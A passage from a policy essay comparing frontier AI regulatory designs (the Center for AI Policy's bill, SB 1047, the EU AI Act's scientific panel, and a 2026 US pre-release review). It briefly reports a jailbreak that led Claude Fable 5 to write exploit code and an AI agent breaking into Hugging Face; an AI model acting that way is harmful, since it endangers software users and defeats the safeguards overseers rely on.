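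Mowshowitz defended the first of these powers because Congress could still overturn the rule afterwards, but he thought the 20 per cent clause should be removed. He was more sympathetic to a passage that expressly authorises the agency to make policy judgements about which safety measures are necessary. The drafters included it because the Supreme Court has struck down rules on important matters when it doubted that Congress meant to delegate the decision. The passage would strengthen the agency's position in court, and it is also an unusually frank statement that the agency's work is not purely technical.

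The president could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take other steps that the head of the agency considered necessary against an imminent major risk, so the agency's judgement would still matter a great deal. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but could not think of an alternative. He argued that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would not wait for Congress to pass a law, and that it was better to say openly what the president may do.

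Anyone who defied an emergency order, or trained a model after officials refused a permit, would commit a felony with a sentence of 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz pointed out that this gives developers who expect a refusal a reason not to apply.

### Who could work at the agency

The agency could hire faster than most of the government and pay up to 150 per cent of the usual salary for many posts. Its senior staff could not own shares in AI companies or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried about the revolving door between regulators and companies, but he also worried that these rules might be too harsh.

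Like the waiting period that *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested, these rules, as Mowshowitz reports them, guard against companies but not against safety organisations. They would probably increase the safety movement's influence, because excluding people who had recently worked on frontier models at the companies would remove many of the best-informed candidates from outside the movement. Some of the remaining academics, government testers and independent evaluators would be independent of the movement, but a larger share of the candidates would come from it. Applying the three-year gap to people from organisations that had lobbied for the agency would prevent this, but it would leave even fewer people to hire.

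### What the critics said and what the Center answered

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career, and a "democratically unaccountable government jobs program for doomers". Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (prior restraint is the legal term for censorship before publication). Matt Mittelsteadt objected to a clause that tells courts not to strike out an unconstitutional provision but to amend it so that it reduces major security risks as far as the constitution allows.

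Chilson's description is close to Ngo's claim, but adds motives. It overstates the agency's lack of accountability, because the president chooses the head of the agency, the Senate can reject the choice, and Congress can repeal the law. But the rulemaking clauses he quoted in support do make the agency harder to correct. Mowshowitz dismissed the talk of a jobs programme but agreed with Chilson about the 20 per cent rule. An acquaintance of Mowshowitz with experience in politics thought the bill was professionally drafted, but that creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake. Using an existing agency would also have changed who did the work, since the new staff would have joined an institution with its own staff and habits.

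The Center had faced more searching criticism the year before, much of it from readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The Center for AI Policy (2023) introduced itself there while promoting an earlier draft that required licences for models above any of several thresholds. These included a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, and training on more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Readers replied that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, already scored above 70 per cent and were nowhere near dangerous, and that the trillion-token rule would cover almost every recent open language model.

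A member of the Center's team answered that the threshold was meant to lie well short of catastrophe, and that it only marked the models the government could block, not those it would block. This was an honest answer, but it would not reassure anyone worried about officials' power to arbitrate, because a law that covers many harmless models and relies on officials to approve most of them lets those officials decide which models are harmless.

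The commenter 1a3orn expected such an agency to receive thousands of requests. It could examine each one and become so hated that politicians abolished it, approve everything without looking, or do some of both, as he thought the FDA does. He accused the Center of failing to look for the harms its proposal might cause, and complained more generally that people who expected disaster soon were using a varied community to promote their policies. Habryka, who also feared disaster, said he shared some of these concerns. The exchange supports his view that the AI safety field would not act as one body in office. It also suggests that the people most eager to design a regulator may hold stronger views about the danger than the field as a whole.

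Other readers doubted that any threshold could stay narrow. One supposed that algorithms become twice as efficient each year, and so 1,024 times as efficient in ten years. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve about as much as one of 10²⁷ does now, so a threshold low enough to remain safe would eventually cover a large part of the industry. The Center's proposal addressed this with "an expert-led administration" that could adapt the criteria over time. Ngo's word "explicitly" fits here, unlike elsewhere, although the experts need not be safety experts. Another commenter, Raemon, agreed that some such body was needed but thought the people who really understood the subject would probably hate running it.

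The Center for AI Policy dropped its rule about training data during the thread, promised to exempt existing open models, and said it was moving towards tiers and a fast track. All of these ideas except the narrowest appear in the 2024 bill. The bill kept the discretion and gave more detail about who would exercise it. In 2023 the Center had said that it wanted to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government, and a reader had asked who would have the button. Under the bill, a panel of three judges could stop a single model, and the president could stop all models.

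### ControlAI's regulator

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has proposed a regulator with more of its policy settled in advance. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn national AI safety institutes, which test models, into licensing authorities. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and large data centres would need one to operate. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, but approval would be automatic if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

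The plan also bans some kinds of AI outright, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. An expert applying those bans would have less to decide than one of the Center's judges, because the largest value judgement is already written into the plan. But an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and capabilities that trigger the rules, and could order a model shut down. In the American version, ControlAI wants experts to staff this board, a separate group of scientists to advise it, and Senate-confirmed commissioners from both parties to lead the agency. Fees from the companies it licenses might fund the agency. Neither version mentions an appeal. Compared with the Center's bill, the plan gives experts fewer questions to settle and less chance of being overruled.

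### SB 1047 and the licence it did not contain

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months before the Center published its bill. According to the California Assembly's summary of the final version, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a frontier model, be able to shut the model down, assess its risks and take reasonable precautions before release. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves and could have released a model without anyone's approval, but the attorney general could have gone to court if he disagreed.

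Opponents often described the bill as much stricter than it was. The blog post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* mocks claims on Twitter that the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. The blogger was sceptical at first but came to think it was a pretty good bill that people had misrepresented.

A more reasonable version of the fear concerned the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the first versions of the bill would have created to receive developers' certifications and publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. A developer that could rule out dangerous capabilities in its model could claim a "limited duty exemption" by certifying this to the Division under penalty of perjury. A cautious company would have wanted the Division's agreement before spending $100 million on training, whether or not the law required it. A later legislature could also have turned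 the Division into a licensing authority by giving it one more power, since it would already have had the staff and files.

Still, this would not have been de facto licensing, because the Division could not have forbidden a release. It could have advised the attorney general to sue, which would have given its experts real influence over how companies behaved. But a company that went ahead anyway would have risked only a lawsuit, in which the state would have had to persuade a judge.

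### From the Division to the Board

The specialist body changed several times in seven months.

| Stage in 2024 | Specialist body | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Early Senate versions | Frontier Model Division, inside the Department of Technology | Not compulsory; developers certify their own compliance |
| Assembly versions of early summer | The Division, under a new Board of Frontier Models | Compulsory from 2028 |
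| Final version, after the August amendments | The Board alone, with nine members | Compulsory every year from 2026 |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Division's main duties as reviewing the annual certifications, advising the attorney general on possible violations, and issuing guidance, standards and best practices. An early text of *SB 1047* let the Division charge fees, which would go into a dedicated fund that it could spend only with the legislature's approval. At this stage, one office would have needed specialists to write the standards, review the certifications and recommend prosecutions, and in 2024 many of the available specialists belonged to the AI safety community.

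A California Assembly committee proposed amendments that would drop the limited duty exemption and require outside audits from 2028. The amendments would put the Division under a Board of Frontier Models that included outsiders, but they would also let the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and so change which developers the law applied to. In the version in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, both bodies were by then in the Government Operations Agency, a larger department that oversees much of the state's administration, and the Board had five members.

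In July, Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered, asked for the removal of the Division and for less enforcement before any harm occurred. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August, which made the decisive changes and gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. The amendments removed the Division and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Developers would send statements about their compliance to the attorney general instead of certifying it to specialists under penalty of perjury.

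The late text from the California Legislature kept the Board, placed it in the Government Operations Agency and made it independent of the Department of Technology. It had nine seats:

- The governor would appoint five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an expert in AI safety, and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
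- The speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members of its choice.

Safety experts would have had one guaranteed seat in nine. They might have won others, since an academic or a weapons specialist can also be a safety expert, but only with the support of elected politicians. The open-source and industry members could have disagreed with them.

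From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations each year to update the definition of a covered model and govern the audits, and these would have needed the Board's approval to take effect. A hostile board could have held up changes or, with the agency's cooperation, widened the law's reach, but it could not have banned the sale of a new model for being too dangerous.

Abolishing the Division moved the most power away from a specialist body, because it separated the work of writing guidance, reading reports and enforcing the law. Ordinary officials would draft the regulations, a mixed board would approve them, and the attorney general would enforce the law with whatever advice he chose to take. The compulsory audit moved some of the remaining expert work out of government. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer would check whether the developer had complied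 with the law. Guha and colleagues had warned about this arrangement, and several states later based audit laws on versions of it.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). Newsom accepted that the risks were serious. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller model in a sensitive use could be more dangerous, and that this approach might give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on the Board's power, little of which was left by then, so the veto is poor evidence that fear of expert rule defeated the bill.

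### Putting the five questions to both bills

| Question | Center for AI Policy's bill | SB 1047, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The new agency, from considerations listed in the bill | The developer writes its own protocol under a general duty of care; the Government Operations Agency issues guidance and audit rules |
| Who tests the model? | The developer; private technical evaluators help the judges | The developer; an outside auditor checks compliance |
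| Who decides? | Three judges drawn at random | The developer, unless the attorney general goes to court |
| Who can overrule the decision or hear an appeal? | An appeal board, then the courts; the president in an emergency | The courts |
| Who selects and pays the experts? | The head of the agency appoints the judges; the agency charges application fees | Politicians appoint the Board; developers choose and pay the auditors |

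Ngo's claim holds for most of the Center's column and hardly any of SB 1047's. The Center's agency would start soon, work from criteria it wrote itself, and ask about alignment, which is studied mostly by safety researchers. But politicians would choose its head and judges, so a president who did not care about AI safety could fill the agency with people who agreed with him. Under SB 1047, experts would have given advice, carried out audits and voted on regulations, but the company would have kept the decision about its own model unless a court took it away.

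A weaker regulator does not necessarily mean less power for everyone who studies AI safety. SB 1047's audits would have created paid work for outside specialists every year, without any official having to appoint them. This became a problem for one of the bill's backers.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly, an AI security company called Gray Swan launched publicly, selling tools to assess the risks of AI models and make them more secure. Hendrycks had co-founded the company and owned a stake in it, and his organisation's action fund was a co-sponsor of the bill. Critics alleged a conflict of interest. They said Hendrycks was promoting a law that would create customers for his own company, because large developers would have to hire auditors and Gray Swan could do the audits or sell to the auditors.

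Hendrycks replied that he worked on AI safety on principle and in the public interest. That summer he gave up his stake to send a clear signal, and said he would remain an unpaid adviser. He challenged the wealthy venture capitalists who opposed the bill to prove that their own motives were pure by divesting too.

The critics were right that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He owned part of a company that might profit from a duty his organisation was asking the state to impose, which is a conflict whether or not the money influenced him. Habryka's distinction between designing an institution and running it is little defence for someone who owned part of a possible supplier.

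There is much less evidence for the allegation that he supported the bill to make money. He had warned about catastrophic AI for years before Gray Swan launched. A committee added the compulsory audit by amendment months after Wiener introduced the bill. This is only a partial defence, because sponsors usually have some say in amendments, but it does not suggest that the bill was designed around the company. The bill named no auditor, and developers would have been free to hire a competitor. With a threshold of $100 million in training costs, there would also have been few developers to sell audits to at first.

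His divestment removed the financial motive but not the other reasons an expert may have for wanting a mandate, such as influence, work for colleagues, or the satisfaction of seeing one's methods become the standard. He also divested voluntarily, after the criticism had started. The conflict rules in the Center's bill would not have required him to, since they covered the agency's senior staff and not the people who had campaigned for the agency. A rule that barred anyone who lobbied for a compulsory test from supplying it would have forced him to choose between the company and the campaign at the outset, but it would also have excluded some of the few people who knew how to do the tests.

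Hendrycks's challenge to the investors was fair, because some of them had far more money at stake in the bill's failure than he had in its success. But both sides had a financial interest in the outcome, so legislators had reason to discount what each said. They could have asked every organisation that testified, for or against the bill, to disclose what its leaders owned in companies that stood to gain or lose. Hendrycks's stake would then have become public at a hearing, before his opponents could present it as a discovery.

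## The European Union's scientific panel and outside evaluators

Unlike SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act became law. It gives independent experts a formal role in regulating frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's top tier, must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce the risks. They may then release a model without a licence or other prior approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers, tell them to change or withdraw a model, and fine them.

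Outside experts can warn the Commission about a model through a scientific panel, test it on the Commission's behalf, or test it for the developer under a voluntary code. None of these roles lets them forbid a release.

### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act creates the scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel helps develop tests, advises on which models belong in the top tier, assists national authorities, and can alert the Office to systemic risks. Its members may not take instructions from anyone.

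The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission selects up to 60 panel members from people who answer a public call, for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have one to three members, provided that qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries.

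National governments insisted on the quotas, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the work. He wanted the Commission to look for people who had tested frontier models as outside evaluators, and for younger members who would do the work themselves.

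Such people often have links to industry, such as research grants or red-teaming contracts. Zenner thought this acceptable if enough other members had none. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had taken the opposite view a year earlier in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It argued that AI companies had spent years buying influence in universities and that the Commission should exclude conflicts of interest entirely instead of trying to manage them. It also warned that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, citing a recent judgment about a medicine. The final rules are closer to Zenner's position. They do not automatically exclude a professor whose laboratory once took a company's money, but a member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect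 their independence. The panel's secretariat publishes every member's declaration of interests.

The European Commission filled all 60 seats on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission says most members work in universities, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Its list includes someone from every EU country and 11 people from outside the 30 countries. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as their chair. ELLIS, a European research network, says ten of its people are on the panel.

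Several members are safety experts by any definition. Markus Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Yoshua Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risks from AI. Mantas Mazeika works at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose action fund co-sponsored SB 1047. When CAIS (2026) announced his appointment, it described its mission as making sure that safety research shapes how powerful AI is governed, and said the panel's mandate "sits squarely within that objective". This fits Ngo's description of structural power-seeking, although the power is small. Mazeika has one vote in 60 and serves as an individual, alongside specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power.

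The ban on employment and contracts covers only ties with AI companies, like the conflict rules in the American proposals, so an employee of a safety organisation that campaigns for stricter rules can join the panel. The declarations of interest should at least reveal such a tie, since they must cover anything people could reasonably see as compromising.

### From a vote to a decision

If a few panel members suspect that a model on sale in Europe can help unskilled people break into hospital networks, they can start preparing a "qualified alert", the Act's term for a formal warning, without waiting for the Commission to ask. The FDA's advisory committees, by contrast, usually depend on the agency to consult them.

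Panel members may first want documents from the developer, but they cannot demand them. The rapporteur, the member who leads the task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them only if a third of the panel supports the request, and the Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the developer sends. The other 57 members would have to rely largely on their colleagues' account of it when they vote.

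An alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel. Article 90 sets a low standard of evidence, since the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also issue an alert if it thinks a model belongs in the top tier. The Commission may then place the model in that tier, which brings duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

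Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The Office must give reasons when it refuses to request documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain closing an alert, and the panel cannot appeal.

If the Office goes ahead, it informs a board of representatives from the member states, and three panel members advise the Commission on what to do. Under Article 92, the Office can then evaluate the model with its own staff or with independent experts whom the Commission appoints, including panel members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, and make the developer switch off logs that would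 show what the testers did.

When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts do not automatically disqualify anyone. The developer can object to the choice. The rules do not bar the Commission from appointing someone who voted for the alert, who would then be checking their own suspicion. It would be wiser to choose somebody else, though the number of people able to test a frontier model may limit the choice.

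If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply with a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Alternatively, the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

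The Commission does not have to take any of these steps. It can investigate an alert and do nothing further, or test a model and accept the risk. It can also act without an alert. In an urgent case, the 2026 regulation allows it to keep a model off the market temporarily if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This is the nearest thing in the EU's rules to a veto over a release. Unlike under a licensing system, however, a developer that hears nothing from the Commission may release its model.

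### No public alert so far

No qualified alert had become public by December 2026. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none. It does report a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can monitor what models are doing, and self-improving AI. The panel may have sent an alert privately, because the rules do not say that the secretariat must publish alerts. They do require it to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material.

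At least one event might have justified an alert. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes an association of small technology companies complaining that Europe had responded with silence. The panel was then less than two months old, and an alert could not have led immediately to a formal investigation because the Commission's powers had not yet begun. The lack of a public alert since August is a little more informative. It may mean that 31 members could not agree, or that they saw no need for an alert while the Commission was already acting.

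On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first legally binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some asked developers about security, safety and independent outside evaluations. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers when these informal talks are not enough. Experts on the panel have no guaranteed place in the talks.

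### Evaluators whom the developer chooses

Most outside testing in Europe will probably happen without an alert, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which explains how developers of top-tier general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties. The Code is voluntary, but CSET points out that regulators will presume that a developer following it complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

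Signatories to the Code commit to testing their own models and to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators qualify if they have relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Developers have to give them adequate access, for example to a model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of fulfilling it. The Code does not specify how much access is adequate in a given case.

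A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Siméon Campos, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, called the first exception "pretty broad ranging". In his example, if Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little extra to do for them. This saves effort when the smaller models really are weaker, but the developer is the first to judge whether two models are similar enough.

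The other exception, for failed searches, responds to the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a reluctant developer a reason not to look very hard. During the last round of drafting, the think tank interface asked for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search, and for the AI Office to accredit assessors. The Code adopted the default and kept an exemption for failed searches. Accreditation would have moved some of the power over who evaluates models from developers to officials.

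Safety advocates generally welcomed the requirement. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that it addresses long-standing concerns and that the published summaries of safety reports significantly improve on companies' existing practice. Developers were more divided. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, that Elon Musk's company X signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta refused. Signing has legal advantages, so a signature is weak evidence that a company likes the rule on evaluators. X's choice is stronger evidence, because it accepted outside evaluation while rejecting the chapters on transparency and copyright.

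An evaluator's unfavourable report does not stop a model's release, just as Kestrel's could not when Halyard was able to take its model elsewhere. The report's effect depends on whether the AI Office reads it and acts on it.

### Where the experts' influence ends

| Question | The Commission's powers under the Act | Outside evaluation under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The Act sets general duties; the panel helps to develop tests | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed led the drafting |
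| Who tests the model? | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | The developer, and an outside evaluator unless an exception applies |
| Who decides? | The Commission | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes |
| Who can overrule the decision or hear an appeal? | The Court of Justice | The Commission, using its powers under the Act |
| Who selects and pays the experts? | The Commission selects them; it pays panel members only for tasks the AI Office requests | The developer selects them and would normally pay |

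Formally, the panel has no further influence once it sends an alert, except through the three members who may advise on the response. The experts who test a model for the Commission have somewhat more influence. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, so it may lose that option if the evaluator finds nothing. The Commission does not have to respond if the evaluator does find a danger.

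Safety experts probably had the most influence earlier, when they wrote the Code. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Three of them, Anderljung, Bengio and Matthias Samwald, now sit on the panel and can help warn the Commission about developers that follow the Code badly. They know the Code's text better than almost anyone, but they also have a reason to defend it. Signatories are expected under the Code to use at least the "state of the art" in managing risk in many cases, so researchers who invent a better test can raise that standard without a vote on a new rule.

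The AI Office also has its own safety experts. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. A team of that size can check an outside expert's findings on a few models, and its advice may reach the decision-makers more often than the panel's does. To judge how much safety experts influence a decision, an outsider would have to look inside the Office as well as at the panel's votes.

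The Commission also has to consider trade relations, which the experts do not. After it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Restricting a leading American model could start a trade dispute, and the Commission might close a well-founded alert to avoid one. That decision might be defensible, since AI experts are not the right people to judge the costs of a trade dispute. But the Commission does not have to publish the alert or tell the panel why it closed it, so the public might never learn that it had made that choice.

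## The American pre-release review of 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced one frontier model off the market and vetted the first customers of another, within weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The European Commission restricts models under a statute, and a court can cancel its fines, but Congress had given no American agency a comparable power over AI models.

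### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Much of it is about defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers. Section 3 is about new AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave three bodies 60 days to design a review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

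Their first task was to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The tests cover only hacking, so they need network security specialists, whom the NSA already employs. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have required assessing whether a model was robustly aligned, which few people outside AI safety study.

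The second task was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model would count as covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

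Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3, so it is not a general ban on licensing. A later section preserves the powers that departments have under other laws, and adds that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. LawAI had pointed out that the government might achieve some of the goals of licensing through older powers such as the export rules, which the Commerce Secretary used ten days after Trump signed the order.

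### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

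Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw, reports that he gave no basis for the restriction. He did cite laws on exporting civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

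A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. A congressional letter of 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also treats it as a significant new application of the export laws, with consequences for the rest of the industry.

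Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, the day Lutnick's letter arrived, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

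If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But the claim comes from the company that wanted its product back, and the government published no assessment for outsiders to compare it with. Anthropic also conceded that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

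Published accounts put the shutdown at either 18 or 19 days. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, but the shutdown lasted 19 because Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable on 1 July. Some Mythos users waited only two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, and to the foreign nationals whom they or Anthropic employed, while the restrictions on Fable stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

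The US lifted its curbs on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models subject to conditions. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him reserving the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. This arrangement is very close to a licence with conditions, except that the conditions also cover models Anthropic has not yet built.

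Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that in more than 99 per cent of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming, so the settlement makes Fable less useful to people who write software with it. Anthropic and the government worked out this trade-off between safety and usefulness privately.

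### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's review began before Anthropic's had ended. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The restriction lasted two weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

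Lutnick had put Anthropic under an actual licensing requirement, at least for foreign users, while OpenAI received a request. Whether the request amounted to de facto licensing depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model to everyone anyway. Nobody can know, but OpenAI had just seen the government disable Anthropic's best models with a letter and had good reason to expect the same treatment. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

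### Who made the decisions

The table sets the order beside what happened in June, using the same five questions as for the earlier cases.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | A group of security and finance agencies, in secret | No public standard |
| Who tests the model? | The government, during up to 30 days of access | Amazon found the jailbreak; Anthropic and government testers examined the safeguards |
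| Who decides? | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the developer still decides on release | The Commerce Secretary for Fable and Mythos; the administration, by request, for GPT-5.6 |
| Who can overrule the decision or hear an appeal? | Open | Open; Anthropic negotiated |
| Who selects and pays the experts? | Open, apart from the choice of agencies | The companies and agencies that employed them |

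The Commerce Department had a small role under the order. Its secretary was one of several officials the three lead bodies had to consult, and BGR notes that the drafters added him after May. The order does not list him among the people the NSA director consults about which models are covered. Yet Secretary Lutnick signed the letters that shut down Fable and Mythos and later lifted the shutdown. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

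Kessler's answer rules out a formal review between agencies but not a telephone call from the White House, and it would be surprising if a Cabinet member had stopped the sale of a leading American product without one. The White House had been arguing about AI testing for weeks. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted to give security more weight, while advisers such as the venture capitalist David Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow the industry. The GPT-5.6 request is harder to attribute to one person because most accounts name only "the administration".

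The NSA has the strongest formal position but left the least evidence of what it did. Its tests, which were meant to identify dangerous models, were not due until 1 August, after the June restrictions. Lutnick could act first because he had a legal power he could use immediately, while the NSA did not yet have a procedure for its technical assessment.

### What happened to the government's testers

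The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing office for testing frontier models. CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, tests models before release by agreement with developers and used to publish some of its findings.

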